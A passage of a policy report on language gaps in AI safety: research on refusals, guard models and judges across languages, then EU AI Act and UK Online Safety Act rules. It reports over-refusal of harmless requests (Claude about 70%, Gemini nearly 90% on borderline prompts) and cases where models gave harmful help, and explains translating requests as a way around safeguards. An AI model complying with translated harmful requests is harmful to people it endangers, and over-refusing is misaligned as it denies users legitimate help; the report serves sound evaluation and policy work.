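The evidence is more mixed on whether putting a familiar harmful request into a local setting weakens safeguards. In ROK-FORTRESS, replacing American places and institutions with Korean ones made answers about 4 points less harmful on average, but individual models behaved inconsistently. Llama 4 Maverick refused to plan a smuggling route from Mexico to the United States but planned one from China to Korea, while Claude Opus 4.5 gave details about obtaining an untraceable gun in Dallas but refused the same request about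 Incheon, South Korea. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common such reversals are. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, adapting requests to local culture led to more harmful answers from Apertus 8B in every language shown, but to fewer in most languages from three other models.

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of models rather than their answers. They translated harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers adapted the translations to local culture. The team tested small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

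A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers at every stage of its processing. Oppong and colleagues averaged these lists for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The difference, which they call r, represents the signal that leads a model to refuse in English. They calculated the same difference for each African language and measured how much of the English signal it contained:

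share retained = (r in English · r in the other language) ÷ (r in English · r in English) × 100%

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A share of 100% would mean that the full English signal was present, and 0% would mean that none of it was. At a middle stage of processing, the share was 27% for Swahili in Llama and below 10% in the other 11 listed combinations of model and language, several of which were negative.

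Changing the language caused nearly all of the drop. Llama's share for Swahili was 27.3% with plain translations and 27.7% with culturally adapted prompts, and the other combinations also showed small differences. This suggests that, for these models, culturally adapted tests are less urgent than basic safety training in the languages. But the study measured internal signals, not behaviour. A model might refuse a Hausa request through some other internal process, so a share of 2% does not mean it answers 98% of harmful requests.

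### Models that moderate text

The gaps are easier to see in guard models, which are moderation classifiers built from language models. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, three of them guard models, in 11 languages. The test cases came from two published test suites, and native speakers had written or checked them. Some cases were hateful but contained no slurs or swear words, and others were harmless but resembled hateful ones, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it.

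| Language | Hate missed by Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Hate missed by Qwen3Guard 8B | Hate missed by PolyGuard | Harmless text flagged by Qwen3Guard 8B | Harmless text flagged by PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% | 26.2% | 60.7% |
| Spanish | 19.3% | 9.3% | 4.3% | 30.5% | 63.5% |
| German | 33.1% | 15.9% | 5.5% | 31.0% | 65.4% |
| Arabic | 49.7% | 63.4% | 15.9% | 28.7% | 69.0% |
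| Hindi in Latin letters | 72.1% | 77.1% | 40.0% | 19.9% | 56.7% |

PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic cases and missed 15.9% of the hateful ones. Of the 11 languages tested, Arabic had the highest rate of one of these errors and the second highest rate of the other. PolyGuard's developers trained it in 17 languages, including Arabic, so official support for a language does not guarantee accurate results in it.

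The larger Qwen model missed less hate than the small one in nine languages but more in Arabic and Hindi. To check whether these differences reflected only a change in strictness, Sabadin and colleagues calculated how often each model gave a random hateful case a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing would achieve 50%. The average for the other nine languages rose from 65% with the small model to 81% with the large one, but the figure rose only from 55% to 59% in Arabic and stayed at 54% in Hindi. Native speakers classified the same cases with 86% accuracy in Arabic and 92% in Hindi, so the cases were not hopelessly ambiguous.

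These error rates are far higher than the models would have on ordinary text, because the test uses difficult cases. The guard models' developers also built them to check requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. The Hindi results apply to text in Latin letters, which are common in informal Hindi online, but not to Hindi in its usual script. The researchers all have ties to a company that sells moderation tools, though they tested none of its products and used public data. The gaps between languages in how much hate speech the models missed are too large to be chance. For the larger Qwen model, the best and worst languages differed by 68.6 points, compared with about 23.5 from chance alone.

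### Translated prompts and thin datasets

Most of these studies translated their prompts from English. This makes the languages comparable, since every speaker appears to ask for the same thing, but a bad translation can make a model look safer than it is, because a model that receives a muddled request for a weapon may give a useless answer. According to Onuoha and colleagues, Marx and Dunaiski found that translation quality explained most of the remaining variation between languages in how often attacks succeeded.

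Onuoha and colleagues audited 20 datasets, which they split by language into 25 parts: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. One dataset, UbuntuGuard, was translated into Hausa and Swahili by the same process. On its developers' own quality scale, where 70 is the minimum, the Swahili translations of policy documents scored 93.3 and the Hausa ones 66.4. The developers released the Hausa documents anyway. In each language, a single native speaker had checked 20 pairs of texts.

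Some datasets were smaller than they seemed. The paper on the TukaBench test set describes 986 Hausa items, but the developers had released only 300. Four Swahili datasets reused some of the same tweets with different labels, so a model that passes all four has not passed four independent tests. Only six of the 25 parts came with a figure for how often the people labelling that language agreed with each other. For Hausa, the audit found no data on self-harm, not even translated data.

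The size of a language's presence online does not always determine whether it is short of data. Swahili had misinformation data originally written in Swahili, because researchers had collected tweets around a Kenyan election, while French had only translated data. A government or company that wants a proper test in a neglected language can therefore pay native speakers to write one, without waiting for the language to become more common online.

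### Automated judges

Researchers usually have another language model, called a judge, decide whether each answer is harmful, because checking tens of thousands of answers by hand is slow. If the judge is worse at some languages, it distorts the comparison.

Suppose a chatbot's true unsafe response rate is 4% in both English and Amharic. If a judge catches 90% of the harmful answers in English and 60% in Amharic, the reported rates will be 3.6% and 2.4%, and Amharic will look a third safer even though the two languages are equal. If the true rate in Amharic is instead 6%, the reported rate will be 3.6% in both languages, which hides a real gap. These calculations assume that the judge never labels a safe answer as harmful. Real judges do make that mistake, which can raise the reported rates.

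AI models used as judges tend to be weaker outside English. Lee and colleagues compared 14 of them with human experts on 97 of their tasks, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. For Claude Opus 4.5, kappa was 0.80 on the original English prompts and 0.65 on the Korean translations. For DeepSeek V3.2, it fell from 0.71 to 0.59. Kanana 2, a Korean model, did about equally well in both languages, at 0.67. With so few tasks, the exact figures are uncertain, but nearly all the judges did worse on the translations. The TukaBench judge agreed with humans only 69.4% of the time for Hausa, which has far less digital text than Korean.

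Lee and colleagues also tested whether poor judging could explain their main result. With human labels instead, answers were still less harmful in Korean for all five models they checked, though the difference was statistically significant for only two.

A researcher can correct for a weak judge by having people label a sample of the answers. In the invented Amharic case, dividing the reported 2.4% by the judge's 60% detection rate gives the true 4%. But measuring the detection rate requires answers that people have confirmed are harmful. At a true rate of 4%, native speakers would have to read about 1,250 answers to find 50. Even then, the margin of error on the 60% would be about 14 points either way, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from 3.3% to 5.2%.

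The same weakness appeared in a joint test by government AI safety institutes, the public bodies that examine advanced AI models. Their international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has carried out at least three such exercises. The third, published in 2025, tested whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or databases) would take part in fraud or leak sensitive information. Kenya's institute contributed the Swahili part, which had 156 tasks. Native speakers wrote some, and most of the others were machine translations of existing tests. Onuoha and colleagues report that automated judges diverged most from human judges in Swahili, Telugu and Hindi.

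The exercise is a useful precedent because governments pooled their language skills and compared automated judges with human ones. However, it covers only part of what a Swahili speaker needs to know about a model's safety. For example, it did not test responses to messages about suicide, which an agent may handle badly even if it refuses to commit fraud in Swahili.

### How many prompts a fair test needs

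Leading models fail so rarely on direct requests that a test must be large to find a difference between languages. Suppose a regulator wants to tell an unsafe response rate of 4% from one of 2%. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of prompts per language:

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.03 × 0.97) + 0.84 × √(0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98))² ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

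Here 0.03 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference while keeping the average rate the same would roughly quadruple the number of prompts needed.

With 24 languages, the number of official languages in the EU, the regulator would compare English with 23 others. If each comparison carried a 5% risk of a false alarm, it should expect about one false alarm even if all the languages were equally safe. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 23. This raises the critical value from 1.96 to about 3.07 and the number of prompts to about 2,220 per language, for a total of about 53,000 answers. If native speakers spent a minute on each answer, they would need almost 900 hours for a single model. Adding a matching set of harmless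 requests to measure over-refusal would roughly double the work.

Existing tests are much smaller. MultiJail has 315 prompts per language. With that many, a researcher could reliably distinguish a rate of 4% from another rate only if the second were at least nearly 10%. With the 156 Swahili tasks, the second rate would have to be about 13%. Lee and colleagues got around this partly by combining several languages into groups, but a group average can hide one badly served language. Ranking the languages instead is affected by the chance gaps described earlier. Sabadin and colleagues put the average gap between the best and worst of ten languages at 9.2 points with 100 cases per language, even if the true error rate is 10% in every language.

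A large AI company could afford a test of this size. Generating 53,000 answers is cheap, and Shah and colleagues scored more than a million items on an academic budget. The main expense is paying native speakers to write good prompts and check the judge. A regulator could reduce the cost by testing only for larger differences between languages. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that about 200 cases per language are enough to detect a language with an error rate of 20% when all the others are at 10%.

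### BabelSafe, a test built from AI rules

Most safety tests use a definition of harm that researchers or companies wrote for all countries. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) based theirs on 17 laws, draft laws, guidelines and policy documents on AI from governments in 13 jurisdictions. GPT-5 extracted safety rules from each document in its original language, then models generated requests that broke or respected those rules. BabelSafe contains about 51,000 items, 20,000 for testing and the rest for training. It covers Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, English, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish, Turkish and two varieties of French, but no African or South Asian language apart from Arabic.

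Five language models labelled each item, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. On a sample, human annotators who spoke the languages agreed with 81.6% of the labels. The researchers then tested 11 existing guard models but no chatbots, so the results show how well these filters recognise requests that break a rule, not whether a chatbot such as ChatGPT would answer them.

The filters did badly when harmful requests resembled official or professional inquiries. Qwen3Guard 8B caught 44% of simple requests that broke a rule, but only 4% of the professional-looking ones. PolyGuard's rate fell from 67% to 21%. OpenAI's commercial moderation tool caught almost nothing in either group. Llama Guard 3 1B caught 47% of the professional-looking harmful requests but also flagged 45% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between the two. The best existing model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B,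 caught 72% and flagged almost no harmless requests.

That comparison favours gpt-oss-safeguard, because the researchers showed it the relevant rule along with each request. Most of the other filters relied on the general categories of harm that their developers had trained them on. A Turkish rule about AI may prohibit something that those categories don't include, so a miss does not always mean a filter failed at its intended job. The researchers' own model did best, but they had trained it on BabelSafe data.

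A more basic limitation of BabelSafe as a test of safety parity is that each language has its own rules. A filter may score lower in Korean than in Italian because it processes Korean less well or because the Korean rules are harder to apply. A parity test would need to use the same rules in every language. BabelSafe is better suited to testing whether a filter can apply a country's rules in that country's language. Even for that use, Zhao and colleagues caution that it checks text against rules and does not determine whether a company is obeying the law.

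## What the EU AI Act asks, 2024 to 2026

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Unlike the DSA, which regulates online services, it regulates AI systems and the models inside them, with requirements that depend on the risk. As the European Commission explains, the Act bans a few uses and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It also places separate duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Most other systems have few additional obligations or none.

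Some of the Act's provisions specify which language documents must be in. Others do not mention language but are worded broadly enough that they might cover a system that works badly in a particular language.

### The language of documents

Under the Act, a system's provider is the company that puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it. The provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions. According to Recital 72, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these should help deployers understand the system's strengths and limitations and be in a language they can easily understand, as determined by the member state. Article 47 requires the provider to translate its declaration of compliance with the Act into a language that the national authorities easily understand. If an authority asks for further documentation, Article 21 requires the provider to supply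 it in an official EU language indicated by the member state.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amendment of July 2026, reworded another such rule. Under this rule, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation about an AI system "in accessible language and machine-readable format" through the authority that supervises the system. "Accessible" here probably means plain rather than translated.

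All these rules help the organisations that buy or inspect a system. A provider could comply by writing instructions in Maltese for a system that cannot read Maltese. It might not even need Maltese instructions, since Malta could accept instructions in English, its other official language.

### A recruitment tool in Germany and Malta

Suppose a company in Munich sells employers in Germany and Malta a program that reads job applications and rejects the weakest ones. The Commission gives tools that filter job applications as an example of a high-risk system, so the full set of requirements would apply. The harm here is the rejection of a qualified person rather than a dangerous answer, which makes this one of the cases in which safety and quality overlap. The figures below are invented.

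| Language of the application | Qualified applicants | Wrongly rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 9,000 | 450 | 5% |
| English | 900 | 54 | 6% |
| Maltese | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 524 | 5.2% |

A qualified person who applies in Maltese is four times as likely to be turned away as one who applies in German. The overall rate barely reflects this, because it would still be 5.1% without the Maltese applications.

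Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page. A company that sells its tool in Malta can foresee applications in Maltese, so it could hardly justify ignoring them. The provider must then reduce the risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". If more Maltese training data would halve the error rate, the company would struggle to defend the 20% rate, and a warning in the instructions would probably not be enough.

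However, Article 9 doesn't require the provider to bring the Maltese rate down to the German one. The remaining risk only has to be "judged to be acceptable", and the provider makes that judgment first. Before selling the tool, the provider must test it against thresholds that it has set in advance and that suit the tool's purpose. The tool would easily pass a 10% limit for all applications together, but would fail in Maltese if the same limit applied to each language. Article 9 doesn't specify which way the provider should set the limit.

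The article also requires testing to ensure that systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose". A lawyer for the Maltese applicant could argue that a tool with error rates of 5% and 20% is not consistent. The company could reply that consistency means giving the same results from one day to the next. Article 15 slightly supports the company's reading, since it requires systems to perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle", which refers to time.

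Article 10, on data, offers the applicant more protection. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, data sets must take into account the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the provider intends the system to be used. Malta is a geographical setting, and people there apply for jobs in Maltese, so the text covers language without naming it. The provider must also look for gaps in its data that prevent compliance, and for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

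The same article requires data that are "sufficiently representative", a phrase that could work against small languages. A test set of 1,000 applications that matched the tool's actual use would contain only about ten in Maltese. If the tool got 20% of Maltese applications wrong, it would still have about a one in nine chance of handling all ten correctly. To detect the problem reliably, the company would have to include far more Maltese applications than their share of actual use. The rule on data gaps supports doing so, but the article sets no number. The company would not need sensitive personal data for this check, because it can see which language an application is in.

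Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which the provider must declare in the instructions (European Commission, *Article 15*). The company in the example could truthfully declare that its tool correctly passes 94.8% of qualified applicants, but that figure would not show a Maltese employer that the rate for applications in Maltese is 80%. Article 13 adds that the instructions must cover performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate". An employer could reasonably expect a figure for Maltese under that rule, though the provider could again disagree. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also finds legal shortcomings in the parts of Article 15 on a system's resistance to errors and attacks.

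Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a high-risk system. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and a few other uses, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page lists banks and insurers among the other deployers covered, and education and healthcare among the public services. A Maltese ministry that used the tool would therefore have to do an assessment, and it seems a private hospital hiring nurses would too, but a hotel would not. The ministry should notice that some of its applicants write in Maltese, but it would depend on the provider for error rates unless it ran its own test.

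### What the applicant could do

An employer that uses the tool to help decide on applications must tell applicants that it does. The Commission explains that a rejected applicant can ask for a "clear and meaningful explanation" if the decision has legal effects. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an annotated copy of the law, also lists a right to complain to the authority that supervises the market. That authority can demand the provider's test records, and Malta's equality body could request them too. Most breaches by providers and deployers carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

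These rights would be more useful if the applicant knew about the 20%. Her rejection doesn't prove that the tool treats languages differently, since it also rejects qualified Germans, and the Act doesn't require the provider to publish error rates by language. She would need the authority or the equality body to look into it. If the company had also developed the general-purpose model inside its tool, the Commission's AI Office would handle the case instead of the Maltese authority. The authority could ask the AI Office to act, and the Office would have to answer within four months.

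The company could also avoid most of the problem by stating that its tool is for applications in German and English only. The requirements in Articles 9 and 10 depend on the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, so a Maltese employer would then have to read Maltese applications itself or insist on English ones. Reading them itself would protect applicants quite well. Insisting on English would remove the gap from the statistics because there would be no Maltese applications to measure, but it would put applicants who write better in Maltese at a disadvantage that no test of the tool would show.

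Malta probably could not close this loophole by adding its own requirements for providers. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the Act fully harmonises providers' obligations so that systems can circulate freely in the EU, but that the Article 27 assessment is only a minimum, which member states can exceed. On that reading, Malta could require its ministries to test every recruitment tool in Maltese before using it, but could not require the company in Munich to do so before selling it.

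### Application dates and technical standards

The applicant can't yet rely on Articles 9, 10, 15 or 27. They were due to apply to recruitment tools from 2 August 2026, but less than a month before then, the Digital Omnibus postponed them by 16 months. The table shows the current timetable, combining the amended dates with the dates for general-purpose models from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

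| Provisions | Date |
|---|---|
| Original list of banned uses | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI-generated sexual images without consent and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
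| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Even after December 2027, many recruitment tools will remain exempt. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one copy of a system before the rules start to apply, it can keep selling the same version without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A private employer in Malta could therefore buy such a tool in 2029 and use it on applications in Maltese, even if nobody had ever tested it in that language. The exemption may also discourage improvements, because retraining a tool to read Maltese properly might be a "significant change" that brings the whole system under the Act. The law does not specify whether adding or improving a language counts as one.

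The legislators blamed the postponement partly on missing technical standards. These standards are supposed to turn phrases such as "sufficiently representative" into procedures a company can follow, and a provider that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the Act. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. They missed the August 2025 deadline, and in the amending law of July 2026 the legislators still described both the standards and the appointment of national supervisors as delayed.

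The effect on small languages depends largely on what these documents will contain. If the standard on data required providers to test separately in every official language of the countries where they sell, the Maltese applicant would get most of what she needs without any change to the Act. If it allowed one average for all users, the gap in the example would remain even if the provider complied fully. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage accuracy benchmarks, which could include languages too.

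### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

An ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system unless a company offers it for one of the listed uses. Articles 9, 10 and 15 therefore do not cover the refusals and crisis messages that most of the tests described earlier examined. The Digital Omnibus allows companies to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for discriminatory bias in systems that are not high-risk, but it says this "does not create any obligation" to do so.

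The model behind the chatbot may come under Article 55, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Commission presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave (adversarial testing), and assess and reduce the systemic risks. The Commission's examples of these risks are help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, large cyberattacks, escape from human control and the manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs.

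Article 55 doesn't mention language either, but for these dangers a safety gap between languages affects everyone. Suppose a model refused to explain in English how to make a nerve agent, but explained it in Maltese. An attacker anywhere could translate the question into Maltese and the answer back. The model would be only as safe as it was in its weakest language, and a provider that tested only in English would not have measured the risk. Companies therefore have a strong reason to improve refusals in all languages, but much less reason to improve a chatbot's response to a suicidal teenager who writes in Maltese, because no attacker benefits from a bad response. A provider might still have to treat such failures as a systemic risk if they happened on a large scale, but they are very different from the Commission's examples.

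Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter is for models with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's overview, signatories have to evaluate models "across all relevant modalities", meaning forms of input and output such as text, images and sound. The overview's summary of how signatories identify, analyse and accept risks includes no similar requirement for languages.

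Some of the Code's general wording should still lead companies to test in several languages. When companies decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin in case someone gets around their safeguards, and translation is one of the simplest ways to do that. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with few safeguards. Speakers of small languages could use this access to run tests that the company has not thought of, although the company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators.

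The Code's model documentation form is for the AI Office and for companies that build products on the model. According to the overview, it covers licensing, the model's identity, technical specifications, intended uses, integration, training methods, data sets, and energy and computing power. Language is not a separate category, though a provider could mention it under intended uses or data sets. Providers must also publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the AI Office. Even a complete list of the languages in that data would not show whether the model refuses harmful requests in each of them.

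### The 2024 proposal for multilingual assessments

*Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) proposed making testing by language compulsory. Providers of models with systemic risk would have to report how capable each model is in the 24 official EU languages. They would also have to report, for all languages, how easily users can get around the model's safeguards by translating harmful requests. The AI Office would enforce both duties, and independent auditors would evaluate the models with more access than ordinary users have.

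This would have required companies to disclose their results, but not to reach a particular score. Kanepajs and colleagues thought it was too early to require one because there was no authoritative test. They expected published results to let people compare models in their own language and to push companies to compete. They also thought the EU could set minimum levels later, as it had done with emissions. They expected people outside the EU to benefit too, since companies offer largely the same models worldwide. For example, a European report might lead to better protection for Amharic speakers, even though no EU institution uses their language.

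To show that such a test was possible, they ran one on five leading models of the time. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that merely looked harmful, and used Google Translate to produce versions in the other official languages. GPT-4o mini sorted the answers into accepted, rejected and unclear. They then estimated whether the results depended on how much text exists in each language, using a logistic regression:

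P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁X))

For harmful requests, P is the probability that the model accepts the request, and for harmless requests, the probability that it rejects it. X is the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. If β₁ is negative, the failure that P measures is more common in languages with less text.

| Model | β₁, harmful requests accepted | Adjusted p-value | β₁, harmless requests rejected | Adjusted p-value |
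|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.10 | 0.660 | −0.01 | 0.992 |
| Gemini 1.5 | −0.10 | 0.660 | 0.02 | 0.992 |
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | below 0.001 | −0.03 | 0.572 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.06 | 0.660 | 0.03 | 0.572 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −0.19 | below 0.001 | −0.04 | 0.200 |

GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 accepted harmful requests significantly more often in languages with less text. If the amount of text was measured on a natural-log scale, the odds of a harmful request succeeding in a language with a tenth as much text were about 1.4 times as high with GPT-4o and about 1.5 times as high with Mistral. No model rejected harmless requests significantly more often in languages with less text.

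The results for Claude and Gemini are only weak evidence that the models are equally safe across languages. Both estimates are −0.10, not far from GPT-4o's −0.15, but these models accepted so few harmful requests that testing 100 per language could not establish a gap or rule one out. The regression also implies that Claude rejected about 70% of the harmless requests in every language and Gemini nearly 90%. Those requests were designed to provoke refusals, so the rates would be much lower in everyday use. Still, a model that rejects almost every suspicious request will show little difference between languages.

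Machine translation caused errors as well. Models had accepted 19 of the supposedly harmful requests in Latvian, and two of these had become harmless in translation. Kanepajs and colleagues did not compare the automated judge with human ones, a serious gap given how much worse such judges later proved to be outside English. The regression also seems to treat 2,400 answers per model as independent, although there were only 24 languages to compare, so the p-values for GPT-4o and Mistral may be too low. The test was still a useful demonstration, and it cost $134.54 in fees to the companies that ran the models. (On direct requests like these, most leading models have since nearly closed the gap.)

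Neither report became compulsory. Kanepajs and colleagues had seen the consultations on the Code of Practice as a chance to introduce them, but the overview of the finished Code mentions no such reports. In 2026 legislators amended dozens of the Act's provisions but left Articles 53 and 55, which contain the main duties for general-purpose models, unchanged. None of the amendments requires assessments by language.

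### A ban that could cover every language

But one of the 2026 amendments may do more for some users than the proposal would have. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose, as well as any other system for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and which lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it.

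An image generator might refuse to undress a photograph of a real woman when asked in English but do it when asked in Maltese. Anyone can reproduce that result by translating the request, and the provider can foresee it because translation is a well-known way around safeguards. The ban applies if users can obtain the images "without requiring significant technical modification", and asking in another language requires no technical modification. On this reading, the provider would be breaking the law even if its English safeguards worked perfectly. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for most other breaches.

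The provider could argue that its safeguards were reasonable if no other provider's worked better in Maltese, since recital 12 of the amending law measures safeguards against the state of the art. That defence would be weak if competitors' products refused the same request. No court has settled the question, because the ban took effect only days ago. If the reading is right, the EU now has a minimum standard that applies in every language, but only for one kind of harm.

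### Whether the Act implies parity

The best argument that the Act goes further and requires comparable safety is based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, like the argument under the DSA. Article 21 of the Charter bans language discrimination, and Article 22 commits the EU to respecting linguistic diversity. Kanepajs and colleagues point out that, under the Act's preamble, AI should be developed in line with the Charter, and conclude that failing to meet fundamental safety standards in every language could violate Article 21.

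For high-risk systems, the text of the Act supports this argument. Article 9 requires the provider to deal with foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. A provider that sells a system throughout the EU can foresee that people will use it in all 24 official languages. Article 10 requires the provider to look for discriminatory bias and correct it. If the system wrongly rejects four times as many qualified people in Maltese as in German, that is arguably the kind of bias Article 10 describes.

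The best argument on the other side is that EU legislators refer to language when they want to regulate it, as they did in the DSA's rules on risk assessment and disclosure two years before the AI Act. The AI Act sets rules on the language of instructions, declarations and documentation. Its articles on risk management, data and accuracy contain no such rules, and legislators added none when they amended the article on data in 2026. They chose words such as "appropriate", "acceptable" and "sufficiently", which tie the performance required of a system to its purpose, not to its performance in another language.

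The Charter is also a weaker basis than it appears. It applies to EU institutions, and to member states when they apply EU law. Kanepajs and colleagues themselves describe linguistic inclusivity as a legal requirement for state institutions. The Charter reaches private companies mainly through laws such as the AI Act, so the argument still depends on what the Act requires. A right to fundamental safety standards in every language is also a right to a minimum level of safety, not to equal safety.

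If parity means comparable error rates, the second argument is stronger on the current text. The first supports a more modest duty for providers of high-risk systems to check each language they can expect users to write in and, where feasible, reduce the errors they find. The Act requires even less for chatbots, because Article 9 does not apply to most of them. However, a chatbot that the Commission has designated under the DSA must first go through that law's risk assessment, which covers language.

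## National rules outside the EU

The United Kingdom asks social networks and search engines to consider their users' languages when they decide how much moderation they need. In the United States, a few senators have proposed a bill to make moderation "reasonably consistent" across languages. The bill comes closer to safety parity than anything in the DSA or the AI Act, but Congress has not passed it. A separate US rule already requires hospitals to have people check certain machine translations.

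### Moderators for the languages of British users

The Online Safety Act of 2023 requires social networks to protect users in the UK from illegal content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, recommends specific measures in codes of practice. Under one measure in its *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a platform should take into account sudden rises in demand and "the particular needs of its United Kingdom user base" in relation to languages when it allocates resources to moderation. The measure applies to large platforms and to smaller ones that pose several kinds of risk.

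This version of the code is a draft from June 2026 with amendments that are not yet in force. But Ofcom's *Draft illegal content codes of practice for user to user services*, which went to Parliament in December 2024, has the same wording on languages, so the current code almost certainly has it too.

This duty concerns staff and tools, one of the four kinds described earlier, and is fairly weak. A platform only has to "have regard to" languages, and the code doesn't set a number of moderators for any of them. The law treats a platform that adopts the code's recommended measures as having met the related duties under the Act. A platform may take other measures instead, but it must record what they are and why they are enough. For example, a platform with no Urdu-speaking moderators could argue that its classifier handles Urdu well, but it would have to do so in writing.

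The British clause covers more languages than the DSA's disclosure rules, which cover only the EU's official languages. It includes Polish, Urdu and Amharic if people in the UK need them. But the Act applies only to a service's operation in the UK and its effect on users there. The code could lead a platform to hire Amharic-speaking moderators for Ethiopians in London, but people in Addis Ababa would benefit only if the platform also had those moderators review their posts.

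A platform also has a lot of influence over which needs it must consider, because the code refers to those "identified in its risk assessment", which the platform writes itself. If it relies on user reports to find out which languages matter, as X has done, it may overlook languages with few reports.

Under the code, platforms should set targets for the speed and accuracy of their moderation and provide enough resources to meet them. They do not need a separate target for each language. Suppose a platform sets an accuracy target of 95% and makes the right decision on 96% of English posts and 70% of Urdu ones. It would meet the target as long as Urdu posts made up less than about 4% of its decisions. The platform must record its targets and measure its performance against them, but the code does not require it to publish either.

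Speakers of small languages may also be less protected because of how platforms decide which posts to review first. Ofcom wants platforms to consider how many UK users might see a post, how severe the harm could be and how likely the post is to be illegal. A death threat in Tigrinya will usually have a much smaller British audience than one in English. Its severity should offset the smaller audience, but only if the platform recognises the threat. A classifier that works poorly in Tigrinya will underestimate both the severity and the likelihood that the post is illegal, so the threat could end up far down the queue.

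Some of the code's other measures protect speakers of all languages about equally without mentioning language. Certain platforms must use perceptual hashes to compare uploaded images with a database of known child sexual abuse material. A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image that stays similar when someone makes small changes to the image. The language of the caption doesn't affect it. Platforms also check posts against lists of web addresses where such material appears. These methods detect only material that somebody has already identified. They can't detect an adult grooming a child in Somali, which requires a classifier that works in Somali or a moderator who understands it.

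As far as is publicly known, Ofcom has not taken action against a platform for neglecting a language, though it has put some pressure on X over moderation in general. Ofcom (2026) announced in October that X had submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles suspected hate and terror content that users report. Results by language would be especially useful in these reports because X's moderators cover so few languages, but the reports would still miss posts that nobody reports.

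### Chatbots that search the web and chatbots that don't

Whether the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot depends on its functions. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot falls under the Act if it lets users share content with each other or searches more than one website or database. If a chatbot can generate pornography, its provider must check users' ages. A chatbot that does none of these things is outside the Act, regardless of how many people use it.

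Suppose a chatbot encourages a Polish speaker in Leeds to harm himself. Although the danger to him is the same either way, Ofcom may be able to investigate if the chatbot can search the web, but not if it answers only from what it learned in training and has no way to share conversations.

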